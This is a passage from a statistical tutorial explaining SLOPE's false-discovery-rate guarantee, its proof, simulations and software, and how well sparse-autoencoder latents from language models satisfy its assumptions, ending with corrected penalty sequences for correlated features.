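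*Efficient Solvers for SLOPE in R, Python, Julia, and C++* (Larsson, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) includes a real example with 138 metabolites measured in 165 people, 94 of whom had a type of brain tumour. SLOPE selected 11 metabolites in five clusters of equal coefficients, and the lasso selected seven with no clusters. The lasso distinguished patients from healthy people slightly better in held-out data, with an AUC of 0.929 against 0.913. (AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient above a random healthy person.) Nobody knows which metabolites are truly relevant, so the example doesn't show whether SLOPE's longer list was more complete or just contained more errors.

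### The theorem

The guarantee that Bogdan and colleagues prove has the following conditions:

- The linear model $y=X\beta+z$ is correct.
- The columns of $X$ are orthogonal and have length 1, so $X'X=I_p$.
- The errors in $z$ are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and the same variance $\sigma^2$.
- The researcher knows $\sigma$ and uses the penalties $\lambda_i=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-iq/2p)$.

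If SLOPE selects the features with nonzero fitted coefficients, then

$$\mathrm{FDR}\le q\,\frac{p_0}{p},$$

where $p_0$ is the number of features whose true coefficient is zero. The bound holds for any number of true effects of any size, and it is exact for finite samples. It does not promise any particular power.

The 2013 report contains a full proof, and its core is short. Scores are in units of $\sigma$, and $R$ is the number of features selected. If $R=r$, a null feature with score $s_j$ is selected exactly when $|s_j|$ exceeds $\lambda_r$, the penalty at the last selected rank.

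Suppose we delete the feature's score and the largest penalty, and run SLOPE on the other $p-1$ scores with the penalties $\lambda_2,\dots,\lambda_p$. Let $\tilde R$ be the number of features this reduced run selects. Bogdan and colleagues prove that if the original run selected $r$ features, including the deleted one, the reduced run selects exactly the other $r-1$. For example, SLOPE selected both features with scores of 4.40 and 4.30, and whichever one we delete, the other's score still exceeds the remaining penalty of 4.265.

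The reduced run never uses $s_j$, and the scores are independent of each other, so the two probabilities multiply:

$$P(\text{feature } j \text{ selected},\,R=r)\;\le\;P(|s_j|>\lambda_r)\,P(\tilde R=r-1)\;=\;\frac{qr}{p}\,P(\tilde R=r-1).$$

As in the proof for BH, each false selection's share of the list, $1/r$, cancels the $r$ on the right. Summing over $r$ and then over the $p_0$ null features gives the bound.

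The result is an equality for BH but an inequality for SLOPE, because SLOPE's reduced run can select $r-1$ features when the full run does not select $r$. For example, SLOPE selects neither of the features with scores 4.30 and 4.28 when both are present, but if we delete either one, the other exceeds 4.265 and the reduced run selects it.

It isn't enough for the proof to show that SLOPE's list always falls between those of the two versions of BH, which both control the FDR, because the FDP of a list in the middle can be higher than the FDP of both the shorter and the longer list. For example, if the three top-ranked features are real, null and real, in that order, lists of one, two and three features have FDPs of 0%, 50% and 33%.

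### Independent errors, orthogonal columns

The theorem requires independent errors, meaning that the error on one prompt carries no information about the error on another. The columns must instead be exactly orthogonal in the table being analysed. Each score adds up errors from all the prompts, and these scores are independent of each other when the errors are normal and the columns are orthogonal. With other error distributions, the scores are usually only uncorrelated, so the step that multiplies the two probabilities may fail.

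Statistically independent columns are rarely exactly orthogonal. Over 5,000 prompts, two columns of unrelated random numbers typically have a correlation of about $1/\sqrt{5000}$, or 0.014, in either direction. Kos and Bogdan (2019), in *On the asymptotic properties of SLOPE*, state that the guarantee no longer holds once the products between columns differ from zero, as they almost always do with random predictors. With thousands of columns, these small correlations add up. Bogdan and colleagues found that on tables of independent normal columns, SLOPE with the BH sequence loses control of the FDR as the number of true features grows.

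Kos and Bogdan prove a partial replacement for the theorem. They assume independent normal columns and multiply every penalty by a constant slightly above 1. As the numbers of observations $n$ and features $p$ grow, the FDR goes to 0 and the power goes to 1, provided that the true effects are strong and that $k^2\log p/n$ shrinks towards zero, where $k$ is the number of true features. This last condition is hard to meet, since $k^2\log p/n$ is about 4.3 even with 5,000 observations and only 50 true features among 5,000. In simulations where it did not shrink, the FDR was still well above its 20% target at 2,000 observations, with about 45 true features among roughly 4,500.

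Orthogonality also requires at least as many prompts as features, so the exact theorem cannot apply to a screen of 32,768 latents on 4,096 sentences.

Another reason not to rely too heavily on the theorem is that it covers only orthogonal columns, where a researcher could have used BH instead. When the columns are orthogonal, a feature's coefficient in the full regression equals its coefficient in a regression on that feature alone. The marginal and conditional nulls then coincide, so a feature cannot pass one test and fail the other because of its correlation with another feature, as B did with A in the previous section. Step-up BH applied to the scores would select everything that SLOPE selects, and sometimes more, with the same bound on the FDR. The theorem shows that the penalties are sensible, but the case for preferring SLOPE has to rest on its performance on tables that are not orthogonal.

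### The first simulation

Bogdan and colleagues first tested a mild departure from orthogonality. They generated tables with 5,000 observations and 5,000 independent normal columns, gave between 0 and 50 features a nonzero coefficient, and repeated each setting 500 times. The noise level was 1, and the procedures could use this value. Every nonzero coefficient was about 4.13, roughly the size of the largest of 5,000 null scores, so the real features barely stood out from the noise.

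They compared SLOPE with two versions of the lasso. One used the Bonferroni penalty at a level of 0.1. The other chose its penalty by ten-fold cross-validation, which fits the model on nine tenths of the data and measures its prediction error on the remaining tenth, holding out each tenth once. SLOPE had a target FDR of 0.1 and used a corrected penalty sequence that accounts for random overlaps between columns.

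| Procedure | FDR | Power |
|---|---|---|
| SLOPE, corrected penalties | about 10% throughout | rises from 45% to 70% as true features are added |
| Lasso, Bonferroni penalty | 10% with no true features, much lower otherwise | below 45% |
| Lasso, cross-validated penalty | about 80% on average | higher than SLOPE |

The cross-validated lasso found the most true features, but about four in five of its selections were false. This comparison is the most instructive because many researchers would choose a penalty this way by default. Cross-validation chooses the penalty by prediction error, and adding a null feature with a small coefficient barely worsens predictions. SLOPE still predicted better than the cross-validated lasso at every number of true features. Part of that advantage may come from the least-squares refit, which the researchers applied to SLOPE and the Bonferroni lasso but not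 to the cross-validated one. The refit does not change which features a procedure selects, so it cannot explain the difference in FDR.

Cross-validation causes this problem for SLOPE as well as for the lasso. Feser and Evangelou (2026), in *Model Selection for SLOPE Models*, recall from their earlier work that cross-validating SLOPE tends to pick the model with the most features among those it tries, which leads to a high FDR. A researcher who tunes the overall strength of SLOPE's penalties for prediction therefore gives up the FDR control that made SLOPE attractive.

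The simulation gave SLOPE favourable conditions, with a correct linear model, known noise and columns that overlapped only by chance. It shows that the columns need not be exactly orthogonal in practice if the penalties allow for small overlaps, but it provides no evidence about latents that fire on the same text.

### Software and the cost of a large screen

Larsson and colleagues maintain SLOPE packages for R, Python, Julia and C++, all built on the same C++ code. Their algorithm alternates between the steps described above and a faster update that changes all the equal coefficients in a cluster at once. It also predicts which coefficients will be zero, leaves those features out of most of the computation, and checks the prediction at the end.

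The packages multiply the penalty sequence by an overall scale $\alpha$ and normally fit models over a range of values of $\alpha$, from one that selects nothing to one that selects almost as much as the data allow. The theorem applies to only one value of $\alpha$, so the default settings need care. If the software has standardised each column to have variance 1, that value is $\alpha=\sigma/\sqrt n$, which is about 0.016 for 4,096 prompts and a noise level $\sigma$ of 1. The FDR demonstration in the SLOPE package documentation fits a single model and includes this factor of $1/\sqrt n$. Elsewhere, the documentation describes tuning by resampling as almost always necessary, which is reasonable advice for prediction but not for controlling the FDR. When the noise level is unknown, the R function can estimate it with an iterative method from Bogdan and colleagues.

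The packages also fit logistic regression, which suits yes-or-no outcomes such as whether an answer flatters the user. The FDR theorem does not cover this case because it assumes a linear model with normal errors.

Sorting takes little time even for a very large dictionary. On a laptop from more than a decade ago, the sorting and averaging steps took about 0.01 seconds for 100,000 coefficients, 0.11 seconds for a million and 1.2 seconds for ten million. Multiplying by the design matrix in every pass takes most of the computing time, and storing the matrix takes most of the memory. A full matrix of 32,768 latents on 4,096 prompts takes about 1.1 gigabytes at standard precision, and one with a million latents would take about 33.

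Most latents are inactive on most prompts, so storing only the nonzero entries can make the table far smaller. If 0.1% of the entries were nonzero, the table for a million latents would need about 50 megabytes. Larsson and colleagues' packages accept tables in this format and can centre the columns during the calculation without filling in the zeros. The R version can also read full tables from disk when they exceed the computer's memory.

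The largest benchmark had 200,000 features and 2,000 observations, with 0.1% of the entries nonzero. The solver reached a strict accuracy threshold within the 30-second limit at all three penalty strengths tested. It reached the threshold before the other solvers in 25 of 27 combinations of dataset and penalty strength. Fitting a whole path of models takes longer, and no solver finished a 200-model path in the time allowed on a dataset with 17,322 gene measurements for each of 536 samples. A screen that fixes the penalties in advance needs only one fit, or a handful if it also has to estimate the noise.

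## Checking whether model features meet the assumptions

The FDR theorem requires orthogonal columns, a correct linear model, and independent, normal errors with equal variance. A researcher can check much of this on the table of activations before fitting SLOPE. Real tables will fail some of these checks. How much that matters depends partly on how many prompts carry information about each feature and how many features the behaviour depends on.

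### Overlapping directions and correlated activations

SLOPE's fit depends on the columns of the table, so the relevant measure of how closely two latents are related is the correlation between their activations across prompts. Interpretability researchers often use the angle between the latents' decoder directions instead, but SLOPE's fit does not depend on those directions.

Superposition forces directions to overlap, but only slightly. By the Welch bound, at least one pair among $N$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions has an absolute cosine of at least

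$$\sqrt{\frac{N-d}{d(N-1)}}.$$

To see why, consider the $N \times N$ matrix of pairwise cosines. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $N$, and at most $d$ of them are nonzero. The sum of the squared eigenvalues, which equals the sum of all the squared cosines, is therefore at least $N^2/d$. Subtracting the $N$ ones on the diagonal and dividing by the $N(N-1)$ other entries gives a lower bound on the average squared cosine, and the largest squared cosine is at least the average. For 32,768 directions in the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M, the largest cosine must be at least about 0.044 in absolute value, which corresponds to an angle of 87.5 degrees.

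Such a small overlap tells us little about the columns. Suppose two latents are each active on 10% of prompts, and we record only whether they are active:

| Cosine between directions | Both active on | Correlation between columns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% of prompts | 0.78 |
| 0 | 1% of prompts | 0 |
| 0.9 | no prompts | −0.11 |

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, make a similar distinction. They define the effective interference between two latents as

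$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij},$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine, $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of inputs on which both latents are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their activations on those inputs. This is zero if the latents never fire together, however similar their directions. (It is not a correlation, because it does not subtract the averages.) In SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, the overlap between directions grew during training while effective interference fell from its peak. In the most constrained SAEs, whose encoder and decoder share the same directions, the pairs that fired together most had cosines near zero. A search for similar directions would have missed the pairs that matter most to SLOPE. In SAEs with separate encoders, the usual design, some of these pairs had positive cosines.

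Angle and correlation are sometimes related. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress a record of which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia text. When the compressed representation was very small, or when training penalised large weights, words with related meanings had similar directions, so "December" could help to reconstruct "Christmas". For SAE latents, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.42 between the cosine of two latents' directions and the similarity of their written explanations. The cosine is therefore a useful hint about the correlation between columns, but it can't replace it.

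### Measuring correlation and near-duplicates

Computing a full correlation matrix for 32,768 columns is practical, since it covers about 537 million pairs and takes 4.3 gigabytes at standard precision. A researcher should look at the most strongly correlated pairs and the groups they form, because the average over pairs is not informative. If an SAE keeps exactly $k$ of $p$ latents active on each input, the average pair is active together on a fraction $k(k-1)/(p(p-1))$ of inputs, whatever the pattern of correlations. With the 40 active latents out of 16,384 that Costa and Tolooshams used, this is about six inputs in a million.

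*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives one way to find the groups. It measures how much knowing whether one latent fires helps predict whether another does, links the top 1% of pairs, and applies a community-detection algorithm. This produced 814 clusters of at least four latents. Some pairs will always be in the top 1%, even if all the correlations are weak, so the number of clusters does not show how strong the correlations are. The measure also does not distinguish latents that fire together more often than chance from those that do so less often.

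Near-duplicate latents seem to be uncommon in SAEs for language models. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examined Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Latents were closer in direction to their nearest neighbours than expected by chance, but few were extremely close. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In SAEs for an image model, a meaningful fraction of latents exceeded that threshold. The comparison used only directions, so it would miss latents that point in different directions but fire on the same prompts.

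### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Even a column with low correlations may not measure what its label suggests. SAE training can distort columns in at least three ways.

In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces a broad latent with several narrower ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one Gemma Scope latent for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with uppercase "L". To detect splits, they trained classifiers on the best $k$ latents and looked for a jump in accuracy when they added one more.

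If each row is a single token, the two columns are hardly correlated, because no token starts with both letters. But splitting reduces power, because a behaviour that depends on the letter now depends on two columns, each with part of the signal. When a rare feature splits into $m$ equally common latents that never fire together, each one's correlation with the behaviour falls by a factor of about $\sqrt m$. A feature with a correlation of 0.20 has a z-score of 12.8 over 4,096 prompts. After a ten-way split, each latent's z-score is about 4.0, below SLOPE's largest penalty of 4.67 for 32,768 features at $q=0.1$.

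Larger SAEs can also combine features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) describe a small SAE with three latents for colours and three for shapes. A larger one might have nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one has to be active at a time. The table would then have no column for blue, and a behaviour that depended on blue would depend on the three columns for blue shapes. When they decomposed a real latent for "Einstein", they found components for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A screen for a behaviour related to Germany could therefore select the Einstein latent.

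Feature absorption happens when one feature always accompanies another. Chanin and colleagues show this with a toy model in which feature 0 is active on 25% of inputs and feature 1 on 5%, but only when feature 0 is also active. The sparsity penalty is lower when the SAE uses one latent instead of two, so it learns a latent 1 that represents both features together and a latent 0 that switches off whenever feature 1 is present. If we record only whether each is active, the correlation is 0.40 between the two features but −0.11 between the two latents. Columns can therefore have a low correlation even when the underlying features are closely related.

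A behaviour that depends only on feature 0 now has nonzero coefficients on both latents. Selecting latent 1 is statistically correct, but a researcher who labelled that latent from the inputs that activate it would attribute the behaviour to feature 1. The same thing happened in Gemma Scope. One latent fired on most tokens starting with "S" but not on "short", which activated its own latent instead. Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, and this effect disappeared when the researchers removed the latent's "starts with S" component before the ablation. The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, with higher rates in wider and sparser SAEs.

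Feature hedging results from having too few latents. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single latent on two features, one of which was active only when the other was. The latent mainly tracked the more common feature but included a component of the other about a quarter as large, because the mixture reduced reconstruction error. When the features were negatively correlated, the component was negative. To measure hedging in real SAEs, the researchers added 64 latents, continued training, and checked whether the existing directions moved along the new ones more than expected by chance. Across widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, every SAE showed some hedging, and it was much worse at 4,096 latents or fewer.

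*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found similar mixing in a toy SAE that appears to have had enough latents but was slightly too sparse, with an average of 1.8 active instead of the correct 2. A hedged column can have a nonzero coefficient because of a feature that has no column of its own. This is the missing-feature problem from earlier, except that the selected column now partly contains the missing feature. Changing the dictionary's size does not solve this, because a wider SAE has less hedging but more absorption.

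### Different seeds give different columns

Two SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds can have quite different latents. Researchers usually count a latent as recurring if the other SAE has one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

| Model | Latents per SAE | Share that recur in another SAE | What has to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% on average | decoder |
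| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% | encoder and decoder |
| Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% | encoder and decoder |
| Gemma 3 4B | 262,144 | 4.8% | encoder and decoder |

The GPT-2 figure comes from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), the next two from *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), and the last from *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). The table can't isolate the effect of dictionary size because the studies differ in many other ways, but Paulo and Belrose also found less agreement in larger SAEs when they held the other factors constant. Across nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of latents appeared in only one.

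Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs and found that about 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% recurred in at most 5%. With more training, the second group levelled off at about 8%. Basic ReLU SAEs were more stable, with 81% of latents recurring almost always, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately. Removing unstable latents had little effect on the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones.

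As a group, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. But each SAE divided that region differently, which means a finding about the region may replicate even if a finding about a single latent does not. A simple precaution is to repeat the screen with an SAE trained from another seed and check whether the selected latents have counterparts in it.

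A latent that recurs can still be wrong, since absorption and hedging follow from the training objective and may recur too. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial activations with 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. On a real model, SAEs with random components kept fixed during training scored 0.69 on a test of how well individual latents track concepts, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.72. A column can therefore predict a behaviour well without corresponding to a distinct feature of the model.

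### Are raw neurons better?

Neurons avoid some of these problems. They are part of the model, so they don't depend on an SAE's seed or reconstruction error, and there are fewer of them than SAE features. A feed-forward layer in Pythia-70M has 2,048 neurons, so a table with 4,096 prompts can have more rows than columns.

But neurons often respond to mixtures of features. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers that could use at most $k$ neurons to recognise more than 100 properties of text in seven models. In early layers, they found combinations of neurons in which each neuron responded to many unrelated phrases. In middle layers, some properties, such as whether the text is Python code, seemed to have dedicated neurons. A SLOPE screen of early-layer neurons would often have to select several neurons for one property, and each of those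 neurons would also respond to other properties.

Some latents are nearly copies of neurons, so the two options partly overlap. In the Gemma 3 SAEs from the table above, 4.4% of latents closely matched a single neuron. Of these, 83% recurred with a different seed, compared with 1.2% of the rest. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that researchers should get as much as they can from neurons before turning to other units, though it acknowledges that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Screening the neurons as well takes little extra work and shows whether the SAE has added anything.

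### Latents that are active on few prompts

"Sparse" can mean that a behaviour depends on few features, which SLOPE needs, or that a latent is active on few prompts, which can make SLOPE fail.

A latent active on 0.1% of 4,096 prompts is active on about four of them. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents are active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, or about 18 and 7 rows in a table with one token from each of the 4,096 prompts. The "dense" latents in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) are among the exceptions, active on more than 10% of tokens.

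Standardising a column with four active rows puts each of those rows about 32 standard deviations above the mean. The latent's score then depends almost entirely on the outcomes for those four prompts. If half of all prompts show the behaviour, the score cannot exceed 2, even when all four do. SLOPE therefore cannot select this latent with penalties above 4.

If the behaviour is rare, the opposite happens. Suppose 1% of prompts show it and the latent is null. There is about a 4% chance that at least one of the four prompts that activate the latent shows the behaviour. A single match gives a score of 4.8, which is above SLOPE's largest penalty of 4.67, so with 10,000 such latents we should expect roughly 390 false selections. If scores were normally distributed, as the theorem assumes, a null latent would have only a 3-in-a-million chance of exceeding that penalty.

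Rare latents also create correlations by chance. Two unrelated latents that are each active on four prompts have a 0.4% chance of sharing one prompt, and if they do, their columns have a correlation of about 0.25. If all 32,768 latents were this rare, about two million pairs would share a prompt. These correlations would not recur with new prompts, but they affect the fit in the table being analysed.

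The best remedy is to collect prompts so that about half show the behaviour, and to drop latents that are active on fewer than a minimum number of prompts. This minimum should not depend on the outcome. With balanced outcomes and at least 20 active prompts, a latent's score is much closer to normally distributed. A latent still needs at least 22 active prompts to reach a score of 4.67, even if all of them have the same outcome.

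Another option is to summarise a whole prompt by each latent's maximum or average activation, which leaves fewer zeros. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) tested both maximum activations and activations on the last token. Pooling this way makes the columns less specific. Gurnee and colleagues point out that averaging activations over a French text cannot distinguish a neuron for French nouns from one for French verbs. Longer prompts also give every latent more chances to fire, so differences in prompt length can make many maximum-activation columns correlated.

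### Behaviours that depend on few features

There is some evidence that behaviours depend on few latents. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on latents for 113 yes-or-no tasks. For eight tasks, they also tested the classifiers on inputs unlike the training data, and looked more closely at three where the classifiers did poorly. In two of the three, including recognising the phrase "living room", a classifier using one well-chosen latent did better than one using eight.

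On the standard tests, however, classifiers using more latents performed better, and the researchers used 128 when they wanted the best performance. More recent work also tends to find groups of latents. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) needed several latents for each part of speech. Of the 498 it used in total, 12% were used for more than one category. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found several latents behind refusals, some of which seemed to represent harmfulness in one dataset and the model's limited capabilities in another.

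*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) decomposed the direction associated with refusal in Qwen3-1.7B into seven latents, including ones for apology, politeness and official language. Only one of the seven produces the opening word that carries the causal effect. More latents can therefore be associated with a behaviour than cause it.

None of these studies counts the nonzero coefficients in a full regression, which is the number SLOPE's theory uses. A classifier can do well with 16 latents even if hundreds of others have small coefficients. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, between 10,700 and 31,100 latents per example changed when the researchers altered the prompt, and each received a nonzero score for its estimated effect on the output, though most of those effects may be tiny. If thousands of latents have small nonzero coefficients, almost none are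 null, and the FDR will be low even for a list of unimportant latents. A researcher should then ask how many of the selected latents have effects above a minimum size, which the theorem does not address.

Kos and Bogdan's condition, that $k^2\log p/n$ be close to zero, also depends on $k$, the number of relevant features. With 32,768 latents ($p$) and 4,096 prompts ($n$), the quantity is about 0.25 for 10 relevant latents and 6.3 for 50. Splitting and absorption make the condition harder to meet because they divide a single feature among several latents, which increases $k$.

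### Dependent rows and yes-or-no outcomes

It is tempting to use every token as a row, since 41 prompts of 100 tokens give 4,100 rows. But tokens from the same prompt share a topic, an author and often an outcome, so their errors are not independent. If each prompt contributes $m$ tokens, the variance of a null feature's score is multiplied by

$$1+(m-1)\rho_x\rho_e,$$

where $\rho_x$ and $\rho_e$ are the correlations between tokens from the same prompt in the feature and in the errors. With 100 tokens per prompt and both correlations at 0.3, the variance is about ten times too large. About 14% of null features would then exceed SLOPE's largest penalty. If the researcher copies one label to every token in a prompt, $\rho_e$ is close to 1 and the problem is worse.

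Templated prompts cause a similar problem. Chanin and colleagues used prompts that ask for the first letter of a given word, changing only the word. This isolates one ability well, but 4,096 prompts made from 20 templates may contain little more independent information about the effect of wording than 20 prompts. Some latents will fire on every prompt from one template and on none from the others, so their columns identify the template. It is safer to use one row per prompt and many templates, and to keep all the prompts from a template together when splitting the data.

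Yes-or-no outcomes violate the assumption of normal errors with equal variance. This may matter little when outcomes are balanced and latents are reasonably common, because each score averages over many rows. The logistic version of SLOPE needs a different noise level, because if no feature matters, each score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\bar y(1-\bar y)}$, where $\bar y$ is the share of prompts that show the behaviour. This is 0.5 for a balanced outcome and about 0.1 for one that occurs 1% of the time, so penalties calculated with a noise level of 1 would be far too strict. Rare latents can also cause problems if the selected features are refitted in an unpenalised logistic regression, because a latent's coefficient is infinite if every prompt that activates it shows the behaviour.

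The table lists the main checks, assuming one row per prompt unless it says otherwise.

| Assumption | Check | Typical finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns are orthogonal | Correlate every pair of columns in the table itself | Most pairs rarely fire together, but some groups do | The exact theorem does not apply, and the penalties need adjusting |
| Each column measures one feature | Look for labelled examples where the latent should fire but doesn't, and compare SAEs of different widths | Splitting, absorption and hedging are common | A correct selection may have the wrong label |
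| The columns do not depend on the SAE's seed | Match the latents to those of a second SAE | Between 5% and 75% recur | Findings about single latents may not replicate |
| Each column has enough active rows | Count active prompts, and those that also show the behaviour | Often fewer than 20 in 4,096 | Low power for balanced outcomes, and false selections for rare ones |
| Few features matter | See how held-out accuracy changes as more latents are added | From one latent to hundreds | With many relevant features, FDR control is less reliable |
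| Errors are independent | Compare prediction errors within and between prompts or templates | Tokens and templated prompts are dependent | Null features get inflated scores |
| Errors are normal with equal variance | Examine prediction errors, and the share of prompts that show the behaviour | Yes-or-no outcomes fail | The theorem gives only an approximation, which is worst for rare latents and behaviours |

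## Setting the penalties when features are correlated

Penalties that match BH's thresholds suit orthogonal columns. When columns are correlated, SLOPE selects too many null features with these penalties, because its shrinkage creates false signals.

Take features A and B again, with a correlation of 0.6, and suppose the behaviour depends only on A. As in the earlier penalty table, there are 10,000 features, $q=0.1$, every column has length 1 and the noise level is 1. The top penalty makes SLOPE's estimate of A's coefficient about 4.417 too low. The missing part of A's effect stays in the prediction errors, so B's inner product with those errors is 0.6 times 4.417, or 2.65, before any noise. With noise, it has about a 2.2% chance of exceeding the second penalty, 4.265, compared with 0.002% if the two columns were orthogonal. A stronger effect of A would not reduce this chance, because SLOPE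 would shrink A's coefficient by the same amount.

Bogdan and colleagues write this out for the lasso. Each fitted coefficient satisfies

$$\hat\beta_i=\eta_\lambda(\beta_i+X_i'z+v_i),\qquad v_i=X_i'\sum_{j\neq i}X_j(\beta_j-\hat\beta_j),$$

where $X_i$ is the column for feature $i$, and $\eta_\lambda$ moves a number towards zero by $\lambda$, stopping at zero. The term $v_i$ is the leakage from other features, which is zero when the columns are orthogonal.

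Even unrelated columns have chance correlations of about $1/\sqrt n$. As a result, each of the $k$ relevant features adds about $\lambda^2/n$ to the variance of a null feature's score, raising it from 1 to about $1+k\lambda^2/n$. With 5,000 prompts, 100 relevant features and a single penalty of 4.417, the variance is about 1.39, and the expected number of null features scoring above the penalty rises from 0.1 to about 1.8.

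This explains the loss of FDR control that Bogdan and colleagues found in simulations with independent normal columns. The simulations had 5,000 observations, either 2,500 or 10,000 columns, and up to 100 coefficients of about 20, far above the noise. The lasso with a Bonferroni penalty also lost control of the FWER. Both losses were worse with 10,000 columns.

### A correction for random overlaps

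Their remedy is to raise each penalty to allow for the leakage from the features ranked above it. Suppose SLOPE selects exactly the relevant features, $S$, with the right signs. Its coefficients are then roughly the least-squares estimates minus $(X_S'X_S)^{-1}\lambda_S$, where $\lambda_S$ lists the first $|S|$ penalties. The leakage into a null column $X_i$ is therefore about

$$X_i'X_S(X_S'X_S)^{-1}\lambda_S.$$

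If the entries of $X$ are independent normal variables with variance $1/n$, the expected square of this quantity for $k$ relevant features is $(\lambda_1^2+\dots+\lambda_k^2)/(n-k-1)$. Adding this to the noise variance of 1 gives the corrected penalties. The first stays as it was, and the others follow in order:

$$\lambda_G(i)=\lambda_{BH}(i)\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n-i}\sum_{j<i}\lambda_G(j)^2}.$$

The BH penalties fall more and more slowly down the ranking, while the leaked variance keeps accumulating, so the corrected sequence can eventually rise. SLOPE can't use rising penalties, because the problem would no longer be convex. Bogdan and colleagues find the rank $k^\star$ at which the corrected sequence is lowest and use the penalty at that rank for every later rank.

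In simulations by Bogdan and colleagues, the correction restored FDR control. With 5,000 observations, 10,000 features and $q=0.1$, $k^\star$ is 68. When effects were strong, the FDR stayed below its target even with more than $k^\star$ relevant features. When effects were weak, at about 4, the FDR was very close to the target up to $k^\star$ but rose somewhat in some settings. They attribute this to lost power, which the correction does not account for. When SLOPE misses a feature, that feature's whole effect stays in the prediction errors.

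Kos and Bogdan found the same in their own simulations, where the corrected sequence kept the FDR stable even when there were too many relevant features for their theorem to apply. Nobody has proved that it does so in general. The derivation assumes perfect selection, and Bogdan and colleagues call the sequence "by no means a definite solution".

### What happens with few prompts

With 500 prompts instead of 5,000, and still 10,000 features and $q=0.1$, the recursion turns upward almost at once:

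| Rank | BH penalty | Leaked variance | Corrected penalty | Penalty SLOPE uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.417 | 0 | 4.417 | 4.417 |
| 2 | 4.265 | 0.039 | 4.348 | 4.348 |
| 3 | 4.173 | 0.077 | 4.332 | 4.332 |
| 4 | 4.107 | 0.115 | 4.338 | 4.332 |

So $k^\star$ is 3, and every penalty from the third onwards is 4.332. SLOPE with these penalties is almost the same as a lasso with a Bonferroni penalty. Ranked penalties have an advantage when the cut-off falls as the list grows, but here it falls by only 2%. If we ignore leakage, a feature with a coefficient of 4 has a 37% chance of scoring above 4.332, compared with a 34% chance of scoring above the Bonferroni penalty.

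SLOPE can still select more than three features. But if more than three are relevant, the flat penalties are lower than those the formula gives, and the argument for FDR control no longer applies. With 30 relevant features, the leaked variance would be about 1.2, which more than doubles the variance of the null scores.

The table below gives the cut-off for several sizes of screen at $q=0.1$. The two values for 5,000 prompts come from Bogdan and colleagues, and the others from applying their formula.

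| Prompts | Features | $k^\star$ | Highest penalty | Lowest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10,000 | 3 | 4.42 | 4.33 |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | about 19 | 4.42 | 4.01 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 68 | 4.42 | 3.72 |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 147 | 4.11 | 3.17 |
| 4,096 | 32,768 | about 33 | 4.67 | 4.16 |

The last row matches the size of the running example, which had 200 associated latents. Collecting more prompts raises the cut-off, and so does leaving out features, provided they are chosen without using the outcome. Since $k^\star$ depends only on $n$, $p$ and $q$, a researcher should calculate it before collecting data.

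### When the leakage is not random

Leakage among correlated latents can be systematic, but the Gaussian correction treats it as extra noise that is as likely to be positive as negative. Suppose four uncorrelated features each raise the behaviour strongly, and a null feature has a correlation of 0.25 with each of them. The leakage into the null feature is a quarter of the sum of the first four penalties, or 4.24 with the BH sequence for 10,000 features. This exceeds the fifth penalty, which is 4.06, so SLOPE selects the null feature about 58% of the time. The lasso, which uses a single penalty, would select it 50% of the time. SLOPE does slightly worse because the penalties that shrink the four real features are larger than the one the null feature has to exceed.

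Using more prompts does not solve this, because the leakage is a fixed multiple of the penalties. With 5,000 prompts, the Gaussian correction raises the fifth penalty by less than 1%.

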